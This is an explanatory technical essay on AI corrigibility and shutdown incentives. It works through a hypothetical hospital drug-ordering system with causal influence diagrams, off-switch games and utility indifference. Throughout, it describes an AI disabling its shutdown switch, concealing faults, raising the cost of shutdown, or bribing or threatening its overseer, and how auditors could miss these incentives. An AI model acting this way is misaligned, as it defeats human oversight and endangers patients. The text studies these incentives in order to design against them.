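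Their remedy is to train a separate model of the user's original opinions and reward the system for the clicks this model predicts. This removes the path through the user's changed opinions, but the system still has an ICI on predicted clicks, so it still looks for posts the user would like. The prediction must not include the effect of earlier posts on the user, or the incentive to change the user's opinions comes back indirectly. Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting the clicks each post would get if it were offered individually. A later section discusses objectives that leave out some paths in this way, called path-specific objectives.

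Designers can break a path on either side of X. The 2019 paper shows this with a question-answering system whose answers might become self-fulfilling prophecies, such as a forecast of bankruptcy that scares off a company's investors. Stuart Armstrong proposes tossing a coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer and the system gets a reward of 0 whether or not the answer was right. On tails, nobody reads it, and the system is rewarded if the answer is correct. The system has no incentive to influence the world through its answers, because only unread answers, which can't affect the world, can earn a reward.

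### The hospital as a graph

Carey and Everitt's diagram of shutdown has two decisions, the second being whether to comply with a request. Theorem 18 covers graphs with one decision, so assume here that the drug-ordering system always complies when a working switch tells it to stop. The graph is then:

```
               Fault
                 |
                 v
           +-> Report ---------+
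           |                   |
           |                   v
Decision --+-> Exit cost -> Request --+
           |                          |
           |                          v
           +-> Switch -----------> Running --> Reward
           |                                     ^
           +-------------------------------------+
```

No arrow leads into the decision, because the system chooses before anyone knows whether there is a fault. The structural functions restate the earlier example:

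| Node | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fault | Present with probability 0.3 |
| Report | Shows the fault if there is one, unless the system conceals it |
| Exit cost | 20 if the system closes the manual desk, otherwise 0 |
| Switch | Works every time, or one time in ten if the system disables it |
| Request | The overseer presses if the report shows a fault and the exit cost is below 15 |
| Running | The system runs unless the overseer presses and the switch works |
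| Reward | 10 if the system runs, minus the cost of what it did |

Three indirect paths lead from the decision to the reward, one for each channel:

- **Mechanism:** Decision → Switch → Running → Reward
- **Belief:** Decision → Report → Request → Running → Reward
- **Payoff:** Decision → Exit cost → Request → Running → Reward

The direct arrow from the decision to the reward represents how much each act reduces the reward. By Theorem 18, the graph admits an ICI on the switch, the report, the exit cost, the request and running, but not on the fault. The system would get more reward if it were sound, since ordinary work would then yield 10 instead of 7, but none of its acts affects whether it is sound.

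The path through the switch bypasses the request, so a design that gave the system nothing to gain from influencing the request would leave that path unchanged.

The arrow from exit cost to request represents an overseer who knows about the exit cost and takes it into account. Without that arrow, no path runs from the exit cost to the reward, so the system has no ICI on the exit cost, whatever values the example uses. This matches the earlier result that closing the desk unnoticed gives the system a reward of 6, less than it gets from ordinary work. But keeping the overseer unaware of the exit cost is a poor safeguard, as the case of the newly appointed overseer showed.

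### Where the incentive lies

The example and these calculations are illustrative and don't come from a cited paper. With all four acts available, the system closes the desk and gets 9. To test for an ICI, we keep that decision and the loss of 1 that comes with it, but set the exit cost to 0, its value under ordinary work, as if the hospital had reopened the desk and told the overseer. The overseer then presses the button when there is a fault, which is in three cases out of ten, and the system gets 7 − 1 = 6. Since 6 differs from 9, the system has an ICI on the exit cost.

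If the system had chosen to disable the switch, the switch would work only one time in ten. With the switch in that state and the desk still closed, the overseer never presses it, so its state makes no difference and the reward stays at 9. The system therefore has no ICI on the switch. It has none on the report either, because this overseer would leave the system running regardless of what the report showed.

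Removing acts from the system's repertoire changes these answers:

| Acts available | Best act and reward | Exit cost reset | Switch reset | Report reset | Request reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Close the desk, 9 | **6** | 9 | 9 | **6** |
| All but closing the desk | Disable the switch, 8.7 | cannot affect it | **6** | **9** | **9** |
| Ordinary work and concealment | Conceal the fault, 8 | cannot affect it | cannot affect it | **5** | **5** |

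Each of the four right-hand columns gives the reward after we reset one variable to the value it would have under another available act. If any such act would change the reward, we use one that does. Bold marks an ICI.

Suppose the hospital puts the desk under a contract that the system can't influence. The system's best act is now to disable the switch, which earns a reward of 8.7. If we reset the switch to working, the reward falls to 6. So the system now has an ICI on the switch, although the switch hasn't changed and disabling it is worth no more than before. If the hospital secures the switch as well, the system conceals the fault, and the incentive is on the report. Because the channels are substitutes, an auditor who had tested the original system one channel at a time would have found no incentive on the switch or the report, and might have left both unguarded.

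The graph's cruder answer is more useful to an engineer who plans to close channels one by one, because a path that carries no incentive today may carry one after the next fix. The graph admitted an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on all three channels from the start.

In the second row, resetting the report raises the reward from 8.7 to 9. The disabled switch still works one time in ten, and a clean report would prevent even those shutdowns. Under the definition, any change in the reward is enough, so the system has an ICI on the report. It still doesn't alter the report, because doing so carries a penalty of 2. An ICI means that influence over a variable would matter to the agent, but the agent may not exert that influence.

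This also distinguishes removing an option from penalising it. Under the earlier fine of 3 for closing the desk, the system disables the switch, just as it does when it can't close the desk at all. But the fine doesn't alter the path from the exit cost through the request to the reward. If the exit cost rose to 20 while the switch was disabled, the system would get 9 instead of 8.7, so it still has an ICI on the exit cost.

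### Information and ties

Whether an agent has an ICI depends on what it observes. Suppose that, before acting, the system can run a self-test that shows whether it is faulty. This adds an arrow from the fault to the decision. If the system is not faulty, it does ordinary work and gets 10. If it is faulty, it closes the desk and gets 9. Its average is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7, which is 0.7 more than it gets without the self-test.

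When the test shows a fault, resetting the exit cost to 0 lowers the reward from 9 to −1, so the system has a strong instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the exit cost. When the test shows no fault, the overseer has no reason to press the button, and the exit cost doesn't affect the reward. Anyone who audited the system only while it was sound would see it doing its job and find no incentive to do anything else. The system also has what Everitt and colleagues call a response incentive on the fault, meaning that every optimal policy reacts to it. They suggest that designers may want an AI system to have a response incentive on its shutdown button, so that it shuts down when asked.

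The phrase "for every optimal policy" matters when two acts are equally good. The original system could also be given the earlier option of the pharmacist's check, which costs 1 and yields 9, the same as closing the desk. If the system takes this option, the overseer leaves it on whatever the exit cost, so resetting the exit cost changes nothing. Only one of the two optimal policies then depends on the exit cost, so under the definition the system has no ICI on the exit cost.

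But the system might still close the desk. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a recommender algorithm can hold a user's attention equally well with posts that suit the user's tastes or with addictive ones, so both policies are optimal. At the hospital, raising the pharmacist's cost slightly, to 1.1, would break the tie. Closing the desk would then be the only optimal policy, and the ICI on the exit cost would return. The system has an ICI on the request in every version, because both policies work by preventing a press. An auditor would do better to look for incentives on the request, and on whether the system keeps running, than to rely on finding no incentive on one particular means.

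### What a graph cannot settle

A causal influence diagram can rule out an incentive but can't establish one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) explains that an arrow from X to Y means only that Y can depend on X, since the function for Y may ignore X. Published results sometimes state that an incentive exists when the diagram shows only that it is possible. *MONA* (2025) proposes training an agent to optimise one step at a time, with approval from an overseer who looks further ahead. Its theorem states that at each step such an agent has a control incentive on that step's state and rewards but not on later ones, whereas an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has a control incentive on all of them. The proof relies on Theorem 18, so it establishes that the MONA agent lacks the later incentives, given the diagram. For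 the incentives the theorem says the two agents have, the proof shows only that the diagram allows them.

In practice, though, one might expect at least a slight incentive along most paths. The 2019 paper cites Christopher Meek's result that variables connected in a graph are dependent under almost all probability distributions, and suggests that something similar probably holds for incentives. In the hospital example, suppose the overseer presses the switch by mistake once in every hundred times they would otherwise leave the system on. Closing the desk is still the best act, at 8.9. But a disabled switch would block nine in ten of those accidental shutdowns and raise the reward to 8.99, so the system has an ICI on the switch. That gain is 0.09, while resetting the exit cost would lower the reward by 2.97.

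A graph doesn't show these sizes, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't be used to compare the strength of different incentives. Even with the full model, the gap in the definition isn't the number a designer needs. In the original example, the gap for the exit cost is 9 − 6 = 3, but that calculation holds the system's decision fixed after someone has reopened the desk. A real system would reconsider. If it knew in advance that it couldn't close the desk, it would disable the switch and get 8.7. Losing the option to close the desk therefore lowers its result by only 0.3, so any larger penalty for closing the desk would make it disable the switch instead.

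The test also requires the right graph. Everitt and colleagues show that two diagrams can imply exactly the same probabilities under every policy but different incentives. For example, a hospital's logs might show that the overseer never shut the system down after the desk had closed. The missing desk may have deterred the overseer, or the desk's staff may also have been the people who noticed faults, so that reassigning them kept the overseer uninformed. The system would have an ICI on the exit cost in the first case and on the overseer's information in the second, but the logs could look the same in both. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to reopen the desk without bringing back the old staff and see whether the overseer started pressing the button again.

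Designers know some of the arrows because they chose what earns the system reward and what the switch does. The arrows for the belief and payoff channels are harder to get right than those for the mechanism channel, because they depend on people and organisations, including how an overseer weighs a missing desk against a faulty system. If the modeller forgets an arrow, the test can miss an incentive. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm for constructing influence diagrams, but the modeller must already have a causal graph. For each variable that contributes value of its own, the algorithm adds a value node and draws arrows into it from the variable and its immediate effects.

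An agent's beliefs may also differ from the correct graph. A system that doesn't realise the overseer cares about the exit cost won't close the desk for that reason, even though the correct graph contains the path. Ward and colleagues note that a model can represent either the agent's beliefs or reality, and that people usually model the agent's beliefs when judging what it intends.

### Side effects and intentions

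An ICI covers only the means by which an agent gains reward, so it leaves out side effects. Everitt and colleagues point out that every optimal policy may affect a variable in the same way even when there is no ICI on it. The hospital whose staff gradually forget how to order drugs by hand is an example. The system's ordinary work raises the exit cost and leaves humans worse off, but the higher exit cost earns the system no reward.

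Ward and colleagues define intention in a way that makes the same distinction. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent with that outcome guaranteed. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He wouldn't start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car. Ward and colleagues prove that the graphical test for intention is identical to the one for an ICI.

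By this definition, the system that closes the desk intends the high exit cost. If ordinary work came with the same exit cost, the overseer would never press and the system would get 10, more than the 9 it gets by closing the desk. It doesn't intend the harm to patients, because it would still get only 7 from ordinary work even if patients were sure to suffer that harm.

Ward and colleagues' definition also covers actions taken for several reasons at once. In their example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her tax, and wouldn't give for any one of these reasons alone. They count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make another action just as good. The system that earns an extra 1.5 in staff savings gets 10.5 by closing the desk. If only the high exit cost were guaranteed under ordinary work, the system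 would get 10. If only the savings were guaranteed, its best alternative would be to disable the switch, for 10.2. With both guaranteed, ordinary work would yield 11.5, so by this definition the system closes the desk both to save money and to stay on.

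## The overseer as a decision-maker with payoffs of their own

In Carey and Everitt's diagram, the human's request is a chance node. A fixed function of what the human knows determines whether they make a request, and it can describe anyone, including someone careless or confused. Carey and Everitt chose this to study the agent's decision problem. The hospital diagram likewise assumes a fixed rule, under which the overseer presses the button if the report shows a fault and the exit cost is below 15.

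The rule came from the overseer's payoffs, though, since 15 is the harm a faulty system does by running. Suppose the hospital starts using the system for stronger drugs, and that harm rises to 25. Under the fixed rule, the overseer still leaves a faulty system on after the system has closed the desk, and patients lose 25. A real overseer would press and lose 20. To predict this, the model has to include what the overseer wants.

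Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, extended influence diagrams to several decision-makers. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, require the arrows in such diagrams to represent cause and effect, and call the result a causal game. To turn the hospital diagram into a causal game, we make the request a decision node for the overseer, with information links from the report and the exit cost. We also give the overseer a utility node for patients' welfare, which depends on the fault, the exit cost and whether the system runs. The overseer now chooses the rule for pressing, which we previously supplied. They pick a best response, the rule that gives them the highest expected utility given what the system does. If every agent's rule is a best response to the others' rules, the rules form a Nash equilibrium.

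Hammond and colleagues add a second layer to the graph to show how these rules depend on one another. Each node gets an extra parent, which represents the decision rule or probabilities behind it. Arrows between these parents show what an agent must consider when it chooses a rule. In the hospital example, one arrow runs from the overseer's payoffs to the overseer's rule, and another runs from the overseer's rule to the system's. Changing the payoffs therefore changes the overseer's best response, which the system takes into account when it chooses its act. In Koller and Milch's terms, the overseer's decision is strategically relevant to the system's.

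The system's rule can also matter to the overseer, who needs to know whether the system alters its reports before they can interpret a clean one. They don't need to know the rule to weigh the loss of the manual desk, because they only need to see that it is gone.

The overseer's payoffs may differ from the patients'. Suppose the overseer would lose their job for pressing the button, and they consider that as bad as 16 units of harm to patients. When a fault appears, pressing is worth −16 to them and leaving the system on is worth −15, so they leave it on, even though the manual desk is open and shutdown would not harm patients. The patients' average payoff is −1.7, the same as when the desk is closed. A system that can threaten or bribe the overseer can therefore avoid shutdown without interfering with the hospital's fallback, and an auditor who checks only whether the wards could cope without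 the system will find nothing wrong.

### What the overseer sees and what they foresee

In a game, the effect of a change depends on whether the agents learn of it in time to choose different rules. Hammond and colleagues distinguish changes made before the agents choose their rules from changes made afterwards. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) also covers changes that only some agents can see.

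An overseer who neither sees nor expects the closed desk still presses at any fault, so closing it earns the system 6, while ordinary work earns 7. Suspicion alone doesn't help the system either, because an overseer who can't see the desk has the same suspicions whether or not the system has closed it. If they press at a fault with probability q, ordinary work yields 10 − 3q and closing the desk yields 9 − 3q, so ordinary work is better by 1 whatever q is. To gain through the payoff channel, the system needs an overseer who observes the exit cost, or at least receives some evidence that changes when the exit cost does.

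Concealment works differently, because it changes the evidence. Suppose the system can either do ordinary work or conceal the fault, and the overseer knows its payoffs. If the overseer trusted every clean report, the system would always conceal. If the overseer distrusted every clean report, concealing would lower the system's payoff by 2 and gain it nothing. In equilibrium, the system conceals with probability 0.62, and the overseer leaves it on after two-thirds of clean reports. The system's expected payoff is then 4.67 and the patients' is 0, compared with 7 and 2.8 under honest reporting. The system would do better if it could prove to the overseer that it could not alter its reports.

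Mishra and colleagues show how a designer can exploit what an agent believes about payoffs. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob each do best by betraying the other, so each serves two years. A designer who wants longer sentences lets Alice alone believe that both will go free if both stay silent. The designer can either change that payoff and tell only Alice, or announce the change to her and reverse it before Bob chooses. Alice reasons the same way in both cases. If she picks at random between silence and betrayal, the expected total sentence rises from 4 years to 4.5.

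An overseer who foresees that the system will close the desk can stop it beforehand. Suppose the system can only do ordinary work or close the desk, and the overseer can stop it before it does anything. Running it is worth −1.7 to patients and stopping it is worth 0, so the overseer stops it. A day later, with the desk closed and no fault yet known, stopping it would be worth −20, so the overseer would leave it on.

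Stopping at the outset is bad for the system too, which gets 0 instead of the 7 it would earn from ordinary work if the overseer could trust it. The overseer will stop at the outset only if they are fairly sure the system will close the desk. If they think this will happen with probability r, running the system is worth 2.8 − 4.5r to them, which is positive for any r below 0.62, so an overseer who thinks the odds are even will still switch it on.

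### Binding the overseer to press

The system closes the desk because an overseer who sees it closed will leave a faulty system on. The overseer could remove this incentive by giving up the choice of whether to press. Suppose the hospital adopts a rule that binds the overseer to press at every known fault, whatever the exit cost. Closing the desk then lowers the system's payoff by 1 without preventing shutdown, so the system gets 6.

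Mishra and colleagues represent such a commitment as an intervention that fixes one agent's decision rule before the others choose. In an example they borrow, a leader can choose T or B, and T gives the leader a higher payoff whatever the follower does. The follower therefore expects T, and the leader gets a payoff of 2. If the leader commits to B, the follower's best response changes and the leader gets 3. The hospital's overseer decides whether to press the button after the system has acted, but committing to a rule that the system knows beforehand puts the overseer in the leader's position.

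With the rule in force, the result depends on what else the hospital has secured. These figures, like the others for the hospital, follow from its invented numbers and not from a cited theorem:

| Situation under the rule | System's best act | Payoff to the system | Payoff to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else secured | Disables the switch | 8.7 | −1.25 |
| Switch secured | Conceals the fault | 8 | −1.7 |
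| Switch and reports secured | Ordinary work | 7 | +2.8 |
| Both secured, but closing the desk saves the system 1 | Closes the desk | 8 | −3.2 |

The rule closes the payoff channel in the first three rows, but patients benefit fully only if the hospital has also dealt with the other two channels. The duty to press doesn't help if the switch is dead, and an overseer who doesn't know of a fault has no such duty.

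In the last row, closing the desk adds 1 to the system's payoff instead of subtracting 1, perhaps because the system earns a bonus for cutting staff. The system gets 8 if it closes the desk and 7 if it does ordinary work, even though the overseer will press the button at every fault. Patients get −3.2, compared with −1.7 if the overseer were free to leave the faulty system on.

More generally, let b be the system's payoff from closing the desk, not counting any effect on the overseer. In the original example, b was −1. Without the rule, the system closes the desk whenever b is above −3, and with the rule, only when b is above 0. The rule therefore helps if b is between −3 and 0 and does harm if b is positive. A hospital that doesn't know b but is sure it exceeds −3 should adopt the rule if it thinks the chance of a positive b is below three quarters.

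### Legal duties to stop

The rule becomes hard to follow if the system closes the desk anyway and a fault appears. Pressing now leaves patients worse off by 20 and not pressing leaves them worse off by 15, so an overseer who cares about patients will want to break the rule. Game theorists call this a non-credible threat, which *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) defines as a threat that a rational player has no incentive to carry out in later stages. If the switch and reports are secure, ordinary work by the system and a promise to press at every fault form a Nash equilibrium. But they don't form a subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires every player's rule to be a best response in each part of the game, including parts that the players never reach. A system that works this out will close the desk, expecting the overseer not to press.

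A legal duty could make the threat credible by changing the overseer's payoffs. Suppose the law fines an overseer who leaves a system on despite a known fault, and the overseer minds the fine as much as F units of harm to patients. Pressing is worth −20 to them and not pressing is worth −15 − F, so they press if F is above 5. The system can foresee this too, so it goes back to ordinary work.

But the fine has to be credible too. A prosecutor would be charging someone whose offence spared patients 5 units of harm, and a court might well look for a reason not to impose the fine. Legislators might even decide in advance to excuse overseers when shutdown would do more harm than leaving the system on. That would give the system its original incentive back, because it could bring the excuse into effect by closing the desk.

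Existing law mostly doesn't go that far. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. Perez points out that such provisions rarely settle who may stop a system, when, or what counts as a safe state. They require a working button, which bears on the mechanism channel, but an overseer who never uses it may comply fully.

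Perez also had two language models classify reported incidents of AI harm, and found that the system was not stopped in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening. Where someone could have stopped the system but didn't, they mostly lacked the technical capacity in cases of physical harm or agentic systems, and mostly lacked the legal authority in cases of informational, economic or societal harm. An overseer who had both but held back because of the exit cost fits neither category, so the figures don't measure how common such cases are.

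People can fail to press a stop button even when pressing it is safe and easy. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026, his shirt tightening around his throat, and died ten days later. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone may press.

A hospital could give the button to someone who doesn't bear the exit cost, such as an outside regulator. According to Perez, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic contested the order but withdrew the models from everyone because it couldn't sort users by nationality. An outside body can therefore force a stop that the operator thinks is mistaken. This makes the outside body's threats more credible, but also makes it more likely to press the button when doing so causes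 harm.

A duty to keep the manual desk open avoids the problem of credibility. If shutdown stays worth 0, an overseer who learns of a fault wants to press, so nobody has to make a threat. Perez's proposed reforms include backups that don't depend on AI and a duty to maintain the capacity to stop. Such a duty works only if the system can't get the hospital to neglect it.

### The off-switch game

Everything so far assumes that the system wants to keep running and the overseer wants patients to do well. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give both players the same goal. Their AI system, which they call a robot, tries to maximise the human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. The robot has an action in mind that is worth U_a to the human, and it moves first. It has three options:

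- It can carry out the action at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U_a.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then allows it, for a payoff of U_a, or presses the off switch, for a payoff of 0.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.

Let π(U_a) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U_a. The value of deferring to the human, Δ, is what the robot expects from waiting minus what it expects from the better of the other two options:

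Δ = E[π(U_a) · U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0}.

A rational human allows the action exactly when U_a is at least 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is then never negative, and that it is positive if the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. Suppose the hospital's drug-ordering system had patient welfare as its only goal and was uncertain whether it was faulty. Running without waiting for the overseer is worth −1.7, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for an overseer who will press the button if there is a fault is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so Δ = 2.8. The system gains from the switch because the overseer's decision gives it information it lacks, just as free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off in expectation.

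This result depends on modelling the human as a decision-maker. If the human pressed the button with a fixed probability, regardless of U_a, a press would carry no information about U_a. Waiting would then be worth some fraction of E[U_a], which is never more than the value of the better alternative, acting at once or switching off.

The game is a case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which the same four researchers introduced in 2016. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to behave from a reward function its designers give it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. In CIRL, a human and a robot share one reward function that only the human knows, so the robot has to learn it from what the human does. Such robots are one kind of assistance agent, which tries to help a person while learning what that person values.

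Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the payoff of shutdown to 0 and say that this loses no generality. That is true for their game, because none of the robot's options changes what shutdown is worth, but it leaves out the payoff channel. The human can always get 0 by pressing the button, so the robot cannot make shutdown worse for them. If we added the closed desk as an option, a robot with accurate beliefs and a rational overseer would reject it, because it lowers patients' expected welfare from 2.8 to −1.7. This protection depends on the robot's goal and beliefs, and it can fail if either is wrong.

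The game also leaves little room for the belief channel. In the lecture slides *The Off-Switch Problem*, Nalisnick points out that the agent has to carry out the action it showed the human, which designers may find hard to enforce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves stress another limitation, that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself.

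### Overseers who make mistakes

An assistance agent defers because it expects the human to choose well. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. They prove that when the robot is certain of an action's value, deferring is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

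Suppose the hospital's overseer makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether or not there is a fault. The value of deferring then depends on how likely the system thinks a fault is:

| Chance of a fault, in the system's view | Worth of acting at once | Worth of waiting if ε = 0 | Error rate above which it won't wait | What it does instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1.7 | 2.8 | 38% | Switches itself off |
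| 0.1 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 29% | Bypasses the overseer |
| 0.001 | 3.981 | 3.996 | 0.37% | Bypasses the overseer |

A system that is 99.9% sure it is sound will bypass an overseer who makes more than about one mistake in 270 decisions. Few human overseers are that reliable. The system would believe it was acting for the patients' sake, but that is little comfort if its confidence is mistaken.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U_a follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

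Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if presses were random. The first term is what it expects to gain because presses depend on the action's value, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the human's responsiveness to that value. If the human is no more likely to allow better actions than worse ones, the first term is zero or negative and deferring can't be better than the alternatives.

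This gives designers a reason to keep their systems uncertain, but too much uncertainty makes a system useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants. The robot was most valuable to customers when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from. Nalisnick adds that an agent that always sees a chance of harm always asks, so nothing gets automated.

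Later versions of the game keep this balance. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), nature first picks the value of the action. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates a preference, and the robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate the human's utilities from it. With a fully rational human, the robot never disables its switch. With a human of limited rationality, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and may disable it even then.

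### When the system is wrong about what people value

The theorems also assume that the robot gives the truth some probability. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses examples to show what can happen when it doesn't. In the examples, a human recommends actions and the system decides whether to follow them. One action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, and the alternative is worth 1. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the system thinks the two equally likely. There is a 0.1 probability that a programming error has flipped a sign, so that the system believes the first action is worth 2 + 52θ.

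A system with the flipped sign takes the first action whatever the human recommends, because it calculates that the action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1. The human's recommendation can change its beliefs about θ but not about the sign, because it is already certain of the sign. In the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which lowers their average payoff by 2.5. Since the human never gains more than 2, their expected payoff is negative however they play. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the system ignores the button for the same reason.

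Carey then hard-codes the system to shut down when told. The human can now recommend the safe alternative and order a shutdown if the system disobeys, which gives an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the system takes the hard-coding into account when it plans. If a faulty system can get the same result without entering the state where the button works, it will, and the expected value is negative again.

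The error in these examples is in the reward function. Carey notes that, with trivial changes to the examples, a wrong prior (wrong beliefs before the system has seen any evidence) leads to the same failure. He also shows how an error can defeat a safeguard proposed by Milli and colleagues, in which a system obeys for a trial period, checks how well its model predicts the human's orders, and defers permanently if the model does badly. Suppose the system treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human chooses the good one every time, so the system concludes that its predictions are perfect and goes on to take the bad one.

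He concludes that people need a shutdown button precisely for cases in which the designers' other work has failed, so the button shouldn't depend on the prior and the reward function being free of serious errors. He recommends a small module that watches for shutdown commands, with code simple enough for engineers to verify, in a system with no incentive to remove the module.

Such a module secures the switch, but an overconfident assistance agent can still influence the overseer's decision by changing the payoffs. Suppose the hospital has installed one, and the drug-ordering system cares only about patients but puts the chance of a fault at 1% when it is really 30%. The overseer sometimes errs, but less often when more is at stake. We can model this with Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' formula for a "noisily rational" human, applied to the difference in payoff between running and shutdown,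 with their error parameter β set to 2. The overseer then switches off a fault-free system 12% of the time when the desk is open, but almost never when it is closed, because shutdown would then be much worse than leaving the system running.

The system expects patients to get 3.81 if it closes the desk and 3.49 if it leaves it open, so it closes the desk to protect them from the overseer's mistakes. At the true fault rate, however, patients get −1.81 with the desk closed and would get 2.46 with it open. When a fault appears, the overseer leaves the system running more than 90% of the time, and the verified module receives no command.

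## Removing the AI's stake in the overseer's decision

An AI system gains by influencing its overseer only if the overseer's decision affects what the system earns. The hospital's drug-ordering system earns 10 if it runs and 0 if the overseer stops it, and that difference makes it worthwhile for the system to close the manual desk. If the system earned the same either way, it would have no reason to influence the overseer.

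*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent that can be made to value the two outcomes, a button press and no press, equally. The agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. A petrol car earns it 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car always earns 1. Without lobbying, people press the button after step 6, but the agent can build nine petrol cars in a step instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. The agent lobbied for delay even when each act of lobbying shifted the press by only a tenth of a step. When each act shifted it by a step and a half or more, people never pressed the button.

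Holtman then varied how much the agent earns for an electric car after the button is pressed. When the value was 1.5, the agent still lobbied to delay the press. At 2.5 it lobbied to bring the press forward, and at 2 it stopped lobbying. Designers would have to find the value that stops the lobbying before switching the agent on. If people chose it when they pressed the button, the agent would have a reason to lobby them about the value. Stuart Armstrong solved this by having the agent calculate the compensation itself.

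### Utility indifference

Carey and Everitt write this idea as an algorithm with two reward functions, R^N for normal operation and R^S for shutting down. H = 1 means the human lets the system run, and H = 0 means the human requests shutdown. The system's policy has two parts. π₁ covers its first decision (at the hospital, what to do about the switch, the reports and the desk), and π₂ covers whether it complies with a request.

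1. For each π₁, find the π₂ that maximises E[H · R^N + (1 − H) · R^S].
2. For each π₁, calculate the compensation f(π₁) = E[R^N | H = 1] − E[R^S | H = 0], using the π₂ from step 1.
3. Choose the policy that maximises E[H · R^N + (1 − H) · (R^S + f(π₁))].

The last step in the paper has R^N + f, but the two cases balance only if the algorithm adds the compensation to R^S. If nobody requests shutdown, the system expects E[R^N | H = 1]. If somebody does, it expects E[R^S | H = 0] + f(π₁), which equals E[R^N | H = 1]. The expected value is therefore the same whether or not somebody requests shutdown, so the system makes the first decision that would be best if no request were coming.

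At the hospital, R^N is the reward used so far, 10 for running minus any deduction for the system's action. For R^S, Carey and Everitt use a penalty of k if the system is still running after a request and 0 otherwise. A system that does ordinary work and is not stopped earns 10. The compensation is also 10, so a faulty system that shuts down on request earns as much as a sound one that runs. Ordinary work therefore scores 10 in either case. Closing the desk scores 10 − 1 = 9, so the system prefers ordinary work.

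Carey and Everitt require that a shutdown request be possible whatever the system does, because otherwise E[R^S | H = 0] is undefined. An overseer who never presses the button after the desk has closed violates this condition. If the overseer occasionally pressed it by mistake after closing, the condition would hold and no score would change.

The compensation also cancels any penalty for continuing to run after a shutdown request. Suppose the system disables the switch, so that it keeps running after nine requests in ten. It expects a penalty of 0.9k after a request, but f subtracts E[R^S | H = 0], so the compensation grows by 0.9k and offsets the penalty completely. However large k is, the system loses only the 1 it gave up to disable the switch. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, credits this argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein.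 The entry concludes from it that one should never put a negative sign in front of a utility function. An agent that can rewrite its own code would have no reason to keep the function that shuts it down.

Some learning systems get a form of indifference from the way they learn. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied learning agents that people repeatedly interrupt and force to do nothing for a while. According to Arbital, a Q-learning agent estimates the value of a situation from the best situation it could reach next. Interruptions don't lower that estimate, so the agent doesn't learn to avoid them. A SARSA agent bases its estimate on the rewards it actually went on to receive, so it may learn to avoid places where people interrupt it. A small change to the algorithm corrects this. Orseau and Armstrong assumed agents that cannot modify themselves, so their result covers only the incentive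 to prevent an interruption and doesn't show whether an agent would keep its off switch.

### Causal indifference

Causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt credit to Jessica Taylor, has no compensation to refund. It chooses the policy that maximises

E[R^N | do(H = 1)] + E[R^S | do(H = 0)].

The algorithm scores every policy in two imagined worlds. In both, somebody has set the request by hand, to "keep running" in one and to "shut down" in the other. The policy can't change how much either world counts toward its score.

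In Carey and Everitt's diagram, both designs cut the arrow from the system's first decision, D₁, to the human's request, H. In the hospital's graph, two arrows lead into the request, one from the report (the belief channel) and one from the exit cost (the payoff channel), and setting the request by hand removes both. The report and the exit cost could affect the reward only through the request, so by the theorem on instrumental control incentives (ICIs), the system no longer has an incentive to control either.

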